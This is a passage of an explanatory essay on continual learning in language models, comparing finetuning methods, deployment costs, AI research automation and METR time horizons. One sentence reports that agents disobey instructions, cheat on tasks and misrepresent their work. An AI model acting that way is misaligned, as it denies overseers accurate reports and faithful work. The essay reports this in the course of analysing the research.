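Forgetting also depends on where the training examples come from. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate answers that somebody else wrote, while in on-policy reinforcement learning it learns from its own answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two by training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning left scores on older tasks nearly unchanged, but supervised finetuning reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing old abilities.

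They explain this by how far training moves the model's outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between a new set of probabilities *q* and an old set *p*:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p)

A model that has to name any even digit when shown a handwritten 4 might at first answer "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% and "7" 20%. Reinforcement learning would remove the wrong answer and keep the ratio between the other two, giving 75% for "4" and 25% for "2". Supervised training on examples that label every even digit "2" would give 100% for "2". Both trained models would always be right, but the divergence from the original model would be 0.22 after reinforcement learning and 1.61 after supervised training.

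In an experiment with a small network and a similar task, the divergence from old to new, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The divergence in the opposite direction, described above, explained nearly as much. The size of the weight changes, weighted by Fisher information much as in elastic weight consolidation, explained only 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

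Supervised training can also limit forgetting. When the researchers constructed supervised examples that were correct and as close as possible to the small network's original answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit of reinforcement learning from well-chosen examples. But the researchers don't know why a larger divergence from the original model causes more forgetting, or whether it does so in the largest models.

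On-policy reinforcement learning needs a reward, which much real work doesn't provide. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, replace the reward with an example of good work. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses one model in two roles. The teacher receives a task and an expert's solution, while the student receives only the task. The student generates an answer, and training adjusts its weights to move its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The model thus learns to do without an example what it could already do with one in its context.

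In a tool-use test, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the problems without an example and 100% with a relevant one in view, so the model with an example could serve as a good teacher for the model without one. The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly with each method. Indirect questions required the model to use the new facts in ways the training questions hadn't directly asked about.

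| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised finetuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Fixed weights, with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

In the bottom row, a model with fixed weights did at least as well as the best trained one when it was always given the right article. Finding that article is harder in practice, but the weights didn't have to change for facts like these.

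The results for skills are more relevant to learning a job. A model trained with self-distillation learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence, and kept its earlier skills. With ordinary supervised finetuning, each skill declined once training moved on to the next. Self-distillation worked better with larger models. On science questions, it did worse than supervised finetuning at 3 billion parameters, but was 4 points ahead at 7 billion and 7 points ahead at 14 billion. This makes sense because the teacher depends on in-context learning, which tends to improve with size.

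However, the method needs expert examples and takes about four times as long as supervised finetuning. The student model sometimes learns odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. Training also still causes some forgetting. With one model that reasons at length before answering, Shenfeld and colleagues raised accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines cases where such methods fail. It links the failures to the suppression of forks, presumably points where a chain of reasoning could have gone another way.

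### Other places to store what a model learns

Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL), a method from 2025, has a model write its own training material. Given a new passage, the model might list the passage's implications, and a copy of the model then trains on the list. Reinforcement learning rewards material that leads to better answers afterwards. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about 33% to 47% on questions about a passage it could no longer see. But as the model learned more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones.

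Cartridges avoid the problem by leaving the original weights alone. The model generates thousands of questions and answers about a set of documents, and training on them produces a short artificial KV cache that works much like having the documents in context. A typical cartridge is the size of an ordinary cache for 2,048 tokens. For the 80-layer model in the earlier example, it would take about 0.7 GB, compared with 11.5 TB for a year of text and thought. It isn't clear how much of a year's work a cartridge that small could hold.

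Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it reads its input. In one version, In-place TTT, the changes are discarded before the next input, so the method is closer to a compact form of in-context learning than to learning on the job, unless a developer saves the changed weights.

Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal from Google researchers, makes the division between context and weights more gradual. Different parts of the model update at different rates, some every few tokens and others rarely, so a lesson could move from fast memory into slower, more lasting memory. The published tests used models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters.

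None of the experiments described so far used a language model with more than 14 billion parameters, and leading models are much larger. Size probably helps, because larger models tend to forget less and to work better as their own teachers in training. But a leading model has many more abilities to lose, including some that no standard benchmark tests.

### Comparing prompts, distillation and reinforcement learning

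Harrington and colleagues ran the most direct test of when weights need to change, comparing eight methods on the same sequences of tasks. They used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and turned its reasoning mode off. After each stage, they also tested the model on earlier and later stages to measure how much it had forgotten and how well it was prepared for the tasks ahead.

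Two of the methods change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Four methods change the weights: supervised finetuning, self-distillation, GRPO (a standard form of on-policy reinforcement learning) and SDPO, which here learns from pairs of better and worse answers that the model wrote itself. The remaining two are Cartridges and In-place TTT.

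| What changed between stages | What worked best | What did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation | GEPA and ACE, which lost their gains in finance |
| Facts in Wikipedia, month by month | GEPA for learning new facts; GRPO among the weight updates | Self-distillation |
| Weak trends in company reports, year by year | Self-distillation and Cartridges | GRPO, GEPA and ACE on future years |
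| A web application, as a result of the agent's own actions | Both methods tested: ACE and supervised finetuning | Every method on ten-step chains |

Each stage in the sequence of subjects had 500 training examples. GEPA's score on finance questions rose by almost 40 points during the finance stage, then fell nearly all the way back after the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above the untrained model's. SDPO finished above the untrained model in finance and biology. Scores for Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed flat or fell.

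This is good evidence that a single evolving prompt is a poor place to store several unrelated skills, but weaker evidence that the skills must be in the weights. Someone using GEPA could save the finance prompt before starting on biology and load it again for the next finance question, much as coding agents load skill files. The experiment didn't test this because it carried one prompt forward. The test also required a different answer format for each subject and gave no credit for answers in the wrong format, so some of the apparent forgetting could be formatting errors.

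To test how well each method learned changing facts, the researchers compared four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. In each of three stages, the model had to learn 500 facts that had changed since the previous snapshot. The researchers also tested it on a separate set of stable facts to see whether the updates damaged other knowledge. GEPA reached the highest scores on new facts, 0.18 out of 1 in the first stage and 0.24 in the third, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on new facts, with a gain of 6.2 points in the second stage. Self-distillation learned little, and its score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

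Harrington and colleagues call this last problem "catastrophic memorizing", in which a model that holds on to its old beliefs can't revise the ones it should. However, many of the Wikipedia changes affected only formatting. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the test with factual changes and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Self-distillation then didn't harm stable facts, so the damage in the original test seems to be mostly an artefact of noisy data. It still didn't learn the new facts. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on new facts in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

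It also failed to learn new facts, probably because its teacher lacked them. In the original method, the teacher is given the new information. Here the teacher was simply the model from the previous stage, so it pulled the student back towards the old answers. The version with an informed teacher got 89% of questions about new events completely right. The comparison shows the danger of anchoring a model to an earlier version of itself, but it is weak evidence about self-distillation as originally designed.

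The financial task was to read a company's annual report and predict whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The model trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, starting from an accuracy of around 50%, no better than chance. With Cartridges, accuracy stayed at about 55% to 58% on both past and future years, even though by the end a cache of 2,048 tokens had replaced 37 million tokens of reports. With self-distillation, accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. GRPO got worse on both past and future years, probably because share prices often move for reasons unrelated to the report, so the reward reinforced bad reasoning.

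These differences may be partly luck, because each year had only 50 test reports and the final score on "future" years can only come from 2020. Random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 predictions right about 6% of the time. A rule of reading only seven particular sections of each report would have made money before the pandemic. GEPA could easily have stored that rule in a prompt but failed to find it.

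In the last setting, which is the most like a job, an agent had to complete chains of steps in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model had failed every chain longer than one step. After supervised finetuning on successful attempts by larger models rather than its own, it reached 40% on three-step chains and 6.7% on ten-step chains. The playbook wasn't tested on held-out chains, so some of its gain may come from chains it had already covered.

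The study's broader conclusion, that different kinds of change need different kinds of update, seems right, but the study doesn't show that any of these tasks requires weight updates. None of the eight methods could search a store of notes or documents, which is the obvious way to handle changing facts and the main practical alternative to updating the weights. The researchers also warn that results might differ for larger models or reasoning models. The evidence for changing the weights is strongest for accumulating several skills in one model, where self-distillation did well in two separate studies.

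### How often the weights need to change

Companies can update a model's weights at almost any interval. They may release a new model every few months or, in principle, give each user a model that changes throughout the day. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, falls between the two. It trains its Composer model by reinforcement learning on real coding sessions and has reported updating it as often as every five hours.

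Cursor's updates show that a company can often change the weights of a commercial product. They also blur the distinction between periodic retraining and continual learning, since a lesson from the morning's use could change the model that afternoon. But programming gives unusually clear feedback, because code either runs or fails and users keep or undo the model's edits. Updates that pool data from many users are also better suited to learning what programmers in general prefer than to learning that one shop stores its electronics prices in cents.

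Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that frequent releases make it unnecessary to update a model's weights between them. This is most convincing for general skills. If a new version is better at accounting than the old one would have been after three months of practice, it hardly matters that the old one didn't practise. Public knowledge also changes slowly enough that a model can usually look up what has happened since its training. A firm can use notes to pass its local knowledge from one version to the next, but a skill that can't be captured in notes is lost unless the developer trains the new version on the experience that produced it.

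Patel makes a related objection in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2026. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users, and says this does nothing to improve the models. He argues that only real use reveals what organisations need and which mistakes the model tends to make when working for them. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has read endless case studies but has never been allowed to take an internship. Even if a model became a Henry Ford within a session, he argues, the learning would be wasted unless it got back into the weights.

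Patel is right that most of what happens in use has little effect on the next model, but "nothing" is an exaggeration. Companies already use some feedback from users when they train new versions, and Cursor goes much further. His point is mainly about which data developers use, and only partly about how often they update. A company could save a quarter's sessions and train its next model on them, which would recover much of the lost information without changing the release schedule.

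There is still a technical reason to update more often. On-policy training needs attempts by the current model, and producing them is a large part of the cost of reinforcement learning. User sessions supply these attempts as a by-product, but after three months the model in training may have changed so much that the old sessions no longer show what it would do. If the results in *RL's Razor* hold for larger models, frequent updates on fresh sessions might also cause less forgetting than one big update on old ones. Fresh sessions are therefore useful, but a company with enough money could produce new attempts in practice environments instead.

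### Why laboratories have been slow to adopt it

Leading AI companies have not widely adopted automatic weight updates from users' sessions, partly because they often don't know what the model should learn from them. If a user stops replying, the answer may have been perfect or so bad that the user gave up. A user may also approve a report whose mistakes nobody notices for a month. Training on every session would teach the model its mistakes along with its successes, and GRPO's results on company reports show how a noisy reward can affect training. Expert corrections are a better signal, but people have to write them.

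Privacy is another obstacle. A law firm may want its model to learn from its cases, but not to use what it learned to help a competitor. If a company trains one shared model on everybody's sessions, the model may later reproduce something confidential. Removing one client's information from the weights is also much harder than deleting a file of notes. Separate weights for each customer would prevent most of these leaks, but then what the model learned from one customer wouldn't help the others.

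Separate weights for each user also take more memory and computation to run. A full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at 2 bytes per weight, so copies for a million users would take 16 million GB. A LoRA add-on of the size that Harrington and colleagues trained for the web tasks would take only roughly 0.2 GB. But a server saves a lot of computation by processing many users' requests together with the same weights, and it loses part of that saving if each user has different weights. Updates also make existing KV caches out of date, so an agent partway through a long task must either reprocess its context or continue with the old version.

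Training adds to the cost. In the study's main experiments, updating the weights of a fairly small model for one stage took up to an hour on a machine with eight high-end processors. If a million customers each needed an hour-long update every day, the company would need about 42,000 such machines. This is probably too expensive for ordinary chatbot users, but it could be worthwhile for a firm that would otherwise pay a large staff. Sharing one update among all users costs far less, which may be part of why Cursor can afford to update so often.

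A company also has to check that each new version still works. It can't test every ability, so it normally relies on many benchmarks, trials with a few users and reports of problems after release. These checks can take weeks for a major model, while Cursor's fastest schedule leaves a few hours. Automatic tests can catch a sudden drop in coding ability, but they may miss a small decline in something they don't cover, and 400 small declines could add up. Safety test results for one version may also not hold for the next. If every customer had separate weights, the company would have to run these checks on each customer's model.

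## Which parts of AI research depend on accumulated experience

Companies would have a stronger reason to update weights, despite the drawbacks, if AI research depended on it. Experienced researchers are clearly better than new ones, but some of their tasks rely on experience more than others. AI could speed up research a good deal without lasting learning if a capable newcomer with good notes could do most of the work, but probably not if most of it needs judgement that takes years to form.

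The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI research in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports what the participants concluded and where they disagreed. It describes two main research jobs at leading AI companies. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments, build simulation environments and collect data. Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get computing power.

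Toner and colleagues also arrange the work in four steps of increasing difficulty: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. The higher steps take longer, and people need more experience to do them. When the report came out, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two.

### Code and experiments

After several months on a project, an engineer knows where things are, which parts break easily and why somebody wrote a strange-looking function. Most of this knowledge can be written down in files. Toner and colleagues quote an account from Anthropic in which new data scientists give Claude Code an entire codebase. Claude Code reads the project's instruction files, identifies the relevant ones and explains which data sources feed which dashboards. Written notes and a long context supply some of what a new employee would otherwise spend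 weeks learning.

When Patel used Claude Code, it undid optimisations. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests preventing this by writing the reason for each optimisation in a comment next to the code, where the agent would see it whenever it considered changing that code. Mowshowitz hadn't checked whether this worked, but human programmers write such comments for colleagues who weren't there when the code was written.

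Experience matters more for reviewing code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the limiting step at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. A good reviewer remembers which harmless-looking changes caused trouble. Engineers can turn some of these memories into automated tests, which keep working even if nobody remembers why they were written.

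Researchers running experiments also have to find bugs that don't cause crashes. If a training program accidentally skips a tenth of the data, it may finish normally and produce a slightly worse model. A researcher who has seen this before will know where to look. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

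Experience may not explain the difference. Since the tasks can take people days, the researchers can't simply be remembering the answers. The model may lack knowledge of similar bugs, which a searchable log could supply, or it may reason badly about the current bug, which a log wouldn't fix. Debugging is also "grindable" in Patel's sense, since a developer can add bugs to a working experiment and check which attempts restore the original result. A model could therefore get much of this experience in training.

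### Interpreting results and choosing what to try

Someone who has run hundreds of experiments knows roughly how much results vary by chance. If a change raises accuracy by one point, they may know that rerunning the same experiment with a different random seed can move it by two. An agent can get that number from a note or by rerunning the experiment. Deciding whether a surprising result is a bug, a fluke or a discovery is harder. Toner and colleagues associate the routine analysis of results with engineers and the interpretation of unexpected ones with scientists, and this distinction seems right. In Continual Learning Bench's series about medical studies, chance patterns apparently misled agents even when they kept all their earlier experience.

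Choosing what to try seems to depend on experience more than any other part of AI research. Researchers call this ability "taste", and it develops slowly because an idea may take months to succeed or fail. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, advises junior researchers to learn more from each result than whether the idea worked, for example by asking which of their assumptions was wrong and whether they could have found out sooner. An agent can also write down its predictions, check them later and log the lessons. It is harder to make those lessons improve the agent's next choice, especially when the next project looks quite different.

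Some evidence suggests that models can acquire taste in training. According to the newsletter *The Capitalist's Conscience*, Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had gone somewhat off course, and asked several Claude models what they would do next. A separate model compared each suggestion with what the person did. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion (November 2025) better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's (April 2026) better 64% of the time.

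This doesn't show that Mythos has better taste than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had done badly. The judge was also a Claude model, which may favour suggestions like its own. The comparison between the two models is more informative because both were tested on the same moments, and the newer one did better without having learned anything on the job.

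AI companies have records of many past experiments, including the ones that failed, so they could probably train a model to predict an experiment's result from its plan. Part of research taste would then become a task that can be graded automatically. Chan and colleagues cite work in which models are already better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will succeed. However, old records are less useful for judging an idea unlike anything the company has tried. Choosing the next step in a session is also much easier than choosing a direction for the next year.

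### Coordinating long projects

The leader of a six-month project remembers why the team abandoned an approach in the first month, whose measurements need checking and what other teams are waiting for. An agent without this information might propose the abandoned approach again. One of Greenblatt's readers distinguished two kinds of long task. In some, each step needs only the output of the previous one, so an agent mainly has to be reliable. In others, the agent has to remember and learn from everything it has done. Coordinating research is mostly the second kind.

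Some lasting memory is therefore necessary here, but it could consist of written records or a context that lasts for the whole project. The records must include the reasons for decisions, because a reason for dropping an approach may stop applying, for example if a new chip makes the approach cheaper to run. Knowing when to give up on a direction also requires taste, which records don't automatically supply.

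Toner and colleagues list three abilities that AI probably needs before it can do most AI research: completing tasks that take people months, handling messy tasks (those with vague goals, a lot of context or other people involved), and learning new facts, skills and ideas as it works. They mention memory and long-context reasoning among the possible ways to provide the third ability, so they don't claim that the model's weights must change.

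### How the remaining work limits the speed-up

Suppose AI can do a share *f* of the work without lasting learning, and does it *s* times as fast as people. People do the rest at their usual speed. The research then goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The share *f* is measured by how long the tasks take without AI. In a 100-day project with *f* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, the AI does its 80 days of work in 8 days, and people need 20 days for the rest. The project takes 28 days, so *S* is about 3.6. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days of human work, so *S* could not exceed 5. If AI can do only half the work, the limit is 2.

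| Share AI can do (*f*) | AI 3 times as fast | AI 10 times as fast | Limit as AI speed grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. When AI is very fast, the share of work it can't do matters far more than how fast it does the rest. There is little public data on how researchers divide their time, so *f* is largely a guess. Coding and running experiments might take up half of their time. If AI could also debug well and interpret ordinary results, an *f* of 80% seems plausible.

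The formula applies only if the mix of tasks stays the same, but people may choose different tasks when AI makes some of them easier. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code. Suppose half of a 100-day project is coding, and a team with an AI that codes ten times as fast asks for nine times as much code. Without AI, the expanded project would take 500 days, 450 of them coding, so AI now does 90% of the work and the formula gives a speed-up of 5.3. But the coding takes 45 days and the remaining work still takes 50, so if the extra code is useless, the team has only shortened the project from 100 days to 95.

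Extra AI work can also replace human judgement, so a company can make up for some lack of taste by trying more things. In the earlier example with *f* = 0.8, researchers might stop deliberating over which variant of an idea to test and have the AI test them all. If this doubled the AI's work but halved theirs, the project would take 26 days instead of 28. More importantly, the limit on *S* would rise from 5 to 10. One participant at the CSET workshop was using AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training models, far more than he could have built himself.

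The formula ignores any shortage of computing power. If the project with *f* = 0.8 also includes 25 days of waiting for training runs, it takes 125 days without AI and 53 with it, so the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.4. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, with the other 10% going to final training runs. An AI that writes code faster doesn't give the company more chips for experiments. A shortage also makes experienced judgement more important, because choosing the right experiment becomes more valuable.

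A speed-up in research labour therefore produces a smaller speed-up in AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that the rate of AI progress would double if the research staff could work about five times as fast. The AI Futures Project, which models AI timelines, puts the figure closer to eight. By the formula, a fivefold labour speed-up requires AI to do at least 80% of the work, or 89% if it is ten times as fast as people. An eightfold speed-up requires at least 88%, or 97% if AI is ten times as fast. Doubling the rate of progress could therefore require AI to do most of the research.

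### Why experts disagree about the remaining work

Most workshop participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very high automation or slower progress that levels off. Toner and colleagues found that they often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation proceeds, and describe four of these:

- **Productivity multiplier, with an explosion.** AI does more and more of the work, and faster progress soon removes each obstacle. A 20% boost grows to 10 times, then 100 or 1,000.
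- **Productivity multiplier, with a fizzle.** Automation increases in the same way, but the additional research doesn't produce enough improvement to keep the process going.
- **Amdahl's law.** Some tasks, such as devising whole new research programmes, stay with people and limit the total.
- **Expanding pie.** AI takes over existing tasks, but progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution.

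In the formula, *f* approaches 100% in an explosion and stops below that under Amdahl's law. With an expanding pie, new human work keeps replacing the work AI takes over. The formula can't represent a fizzle because it measures how quickly a project gets done, not how much the project improves AI.

Data on automation so far may not settle this. If AI can now do half of the tasks, an optimist will expect it to do the other half soon, while a sceptic will say it managed the first half because those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check. Experience matters to both predictions because the tasks that are hardest to check are often those where people rely on it most.

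Cunningham and colleagues show how progress could speed up and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's use to a tenth reduces the total from 100 to 55, but even eliminating it can't reduce the total below 50. They call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as in making a trained model run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. A spurt might therefore come from the work that least needs experience and end when the remaining gains depend on judgement.

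### Whether better learning comes before or after the speed-up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied to Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025. He agreed with most of it but thought flexible learning would arrive sooner. He predicted that AI would first become superhuman at coding, which would speed up the search for better algorithms. This would lead to full automation of AI research and speed it up further. Researchers, by then mostly AI systems, would need months instead of years to find better ways for AI to learn. On this view, human-like learning would result from much faster research, so it couldn't be a condition for it.

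AI companies seem to be following this order. Kokotajlo said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the companies actually plan to automate AI research first so that they can go faster. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt similarly says he thinks AI will probably automate AI research completely before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people.

The weak point is the step from coding to the rest of research. Patel gave even odds of human-like learning by 2032, while Kokotajlo expected superhuman coding in early 2028 and flexible learning later that year. If Patel is right about how much research the problem requires, roughly four years of progress would have to fit into less than one. If coding is half of the work, automating it would at most double the speed, so AI would have to take over nearly all of the research before it could learn as people do. Kokotajlo may think the problem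 is easier than Patel does, in which case a smaller speed-up would be enough.

He also expects AI to have some lasting learning before then. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, the leading company fine-tunes its AI every week and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. A more elegant method replaces this crude one about halfway through 2027. So the scenario includes limited continual learning during the speed-up, and only the human-like form comes later.

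Some AI safety researchers emphasise how little agents have gained from experience so far. Copies of a model collectively accumulate far more experience of AI research than any one person, and much faster. Yet in 2026 they were still worse at carrying a research project from start to finish than capable people with years of practice. Something other than the amount of experience must be missing, and the natural candidate is a good way to turn it into lasting skill. These researchers think that some of this learning probably requires weight updates, because models handle many interrelated ideas badly in their context.

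The observation is good evidence that current memory methods waste most of the experience agents gain in use, but weaker evidence that better learning would be enough to make agents good researchers. Chan and colleagues note that agents also disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. A person who did that might not become a good researcher either, however much they remembered. Better models could also catch up through ordinary training, as the newer model did in Anthropic's comparison.

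The same researchers also argue that finding better ways for agents to learn is a significant part of AI research, so automating the whole field would automate that work too. An early example is the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which edits its own harness in response to its test results. Its score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 17% to 53%. The same kind of test guided its edits, so the gain may not carry over to research. But it shows that an agent can improve how it works without a general solution to continual learning.

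This second argument fits well with Kokotajlo's. If agents improve their own memory and training a little at a time, each improvement can help them find the next, so neither faster research nor continual learning has to come first. The main disagreement is whether agents can start this process without already having good research taste.

### Which speed-ups need lasting learning

Doubling research labour doesn't seem to require more lasting learning than project files and ordinary notes provide, because people can keep supplying the judgement while AI does the coding and runs the experiments. AI would have to be very fast to achieve this if it can do only half of the work, but could be much slower if it can do 80%. A three- to fivefold speed-up is also plausible without updating the model's weights from deployment. For that, AI would also need to be good at debugging and interpreting ordinary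 results, and developers can train both skills before release.

To speed up AI research more than about tenfold, AI must do more than 90% of the work, even if it is infinitely fast. It would then have to coordinate the projects and make most of the choices about what to try, which requires some source of accumulated experience. Shared records would provide part of that experience, and they count as continual learning in the broad sense. We don't know whether records and regular retraining could give AI enough research taste.

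These are speed-ups in labour, and Redwood Research guesses that making AI progress itself several times faster would take much more than a fivefold increase in labour speed. Much faster AI research, in this sense, therefore probably requires labour speed-ups in the range where experience is important. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared, though this figure has been rising. They don't separate the effect of missing experience on the shortfall from that of other limits.

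Regular retraining also becomes a poorer substitute for continual learning as research speeds up. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. If AI progress doubles in speed, a model that is three months out of date has missed six months of progress at today's pace. At ten times the speed, it has missed two and a half years. It would have to rely on notes to understand every important method discovered since its training, including methods that build on one another. Byrnes doubts that a fixed model's context is enough for this kind of novel, cumulative work. A company could add shorter rounds of training between the major ones, but daily rounds on its agents' own research would be a form of weight-based continual learning.

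## What models with fixed weights have achieved in long tasks and AI research

By late 2026, progress with fixed weights had not stalled, as it eventually should if long tasks or AI research required models to update their weights as they worked. In about two years, the length of software tasks that Anthropic's best model could complete with a 50% success rate grew from a few minutes to about twelve hours, and Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as before. But this is evidence about fixed weights only if the weights stayed fixed during the work, which the companies don't always make clear.

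### What the agents could carry over

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has the best-known measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR runs each model six times on each task, independently. An agent can learn from its mistakes during a run, but it carries nothing over to the next run.

In Anthropic's best-documented research experiment, the agents had a shared forum and a store of code. These are forms of external memory, so the agents were continual learners in the broad sense, but the published design didn't include any updates to their weights.

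Less is known about everyday work inside the companies. Anthropic's agents can read project files and take part in Slack chats, but it isn't publicly known whether the company trains its internal models on its staff's sessions with them.

| Evidence | What agents could carry over | Weight updates from the work |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Nothing between runs | None described |
| Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment | Findings and code in shared storage | None described |
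| Anthropic's training-code test | Unclear | None described |
| Anthropic's own research | Project files and chats | Unknown |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | Unclear | Unknown |

Companies keep replacing their fixed-weight models with new ones. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three new internal models between July and October 2026. Each could have learned in training from the mistakes of the one before. Progress from model to model is therefore evidence of what frequent retraining and notes can achieve together, and weaker evidence of what one unchanging model could do over the same months. People inside the companies also worked alongside the agents and could remember what the agents didn't.

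### The growth of time horizons

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent spends on it. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In one common form, the probability of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon (*p* is one half when *t* = *h*), and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 16 hours and β = 1, a model would complete 80% of 4-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

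Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the company's models using METR's time-horizon measure. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours in early 2026. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic puts the more recent doubling time at about four months.

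The 16-hour figure is a lower bound. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, presumably because too few of them are that long. As of August 2026, it had not added any newer models to the chart.

Horizon estimates below 16 hours are also somewhat uncertain. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the results changed a little but generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March. These revisions are too small to change the finding that horizons grew from minutes to many hours.

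The 2025 paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Developers can improve all of these in training before release. Adapting to a mistake during a run is learning from context, which Gwern thought fixed weights made difficult. Models with fixed weights have become much better at it, though they may still do it less well than people.

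### Why one long task differs from months in a job

METR's human times are closest to those of a new employee or an outside contractor. Suppose a contractor needs sixteen hours to fix a fault that an engineer who has worked on the program for a year can fix in two. METR would rate this as roughly a sixteen-hour task, but a model that completes it has done only two hours of the engineer's work. METR chooses self-contained tasks to make the comparison fair, which removes most of the advantage people get from learning on the job. A long time horizon therefore can't show that this advantage is unimportant.

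METR's tasks do test memory within a run. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A thousand separate one-hour problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task. However, the tasks don't test memory from one task to the next. An employee who spent two days on one bug would probably fix the next one faster, whereas METR's agent starts again with no memory of the first. Even a time horizon of several months would show only that a model could finish a long project with no memory of earlier ones, not that it was better at the job in its sixth month than in its first.

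Agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they need fewer steps. A task that takes a person 16 hours may therefore fill less of an agent's context window than its length suggests. Months of work would produce a much longer record, even for a fast agent.

Other differences between METR's tasks and real jobs have little to do with memory. Nearly all of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Most jobs involve other people and can't be scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. So a model with a long time horizon might still fail in a real job because of problems that better memory wouldn't fix.

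### Research with an automatic score

Anthropic's most detailed experiment on automated research concerned weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. It resembles the problem that people will face if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Researchers score a method by how much of the performance gap it recovers:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

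The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

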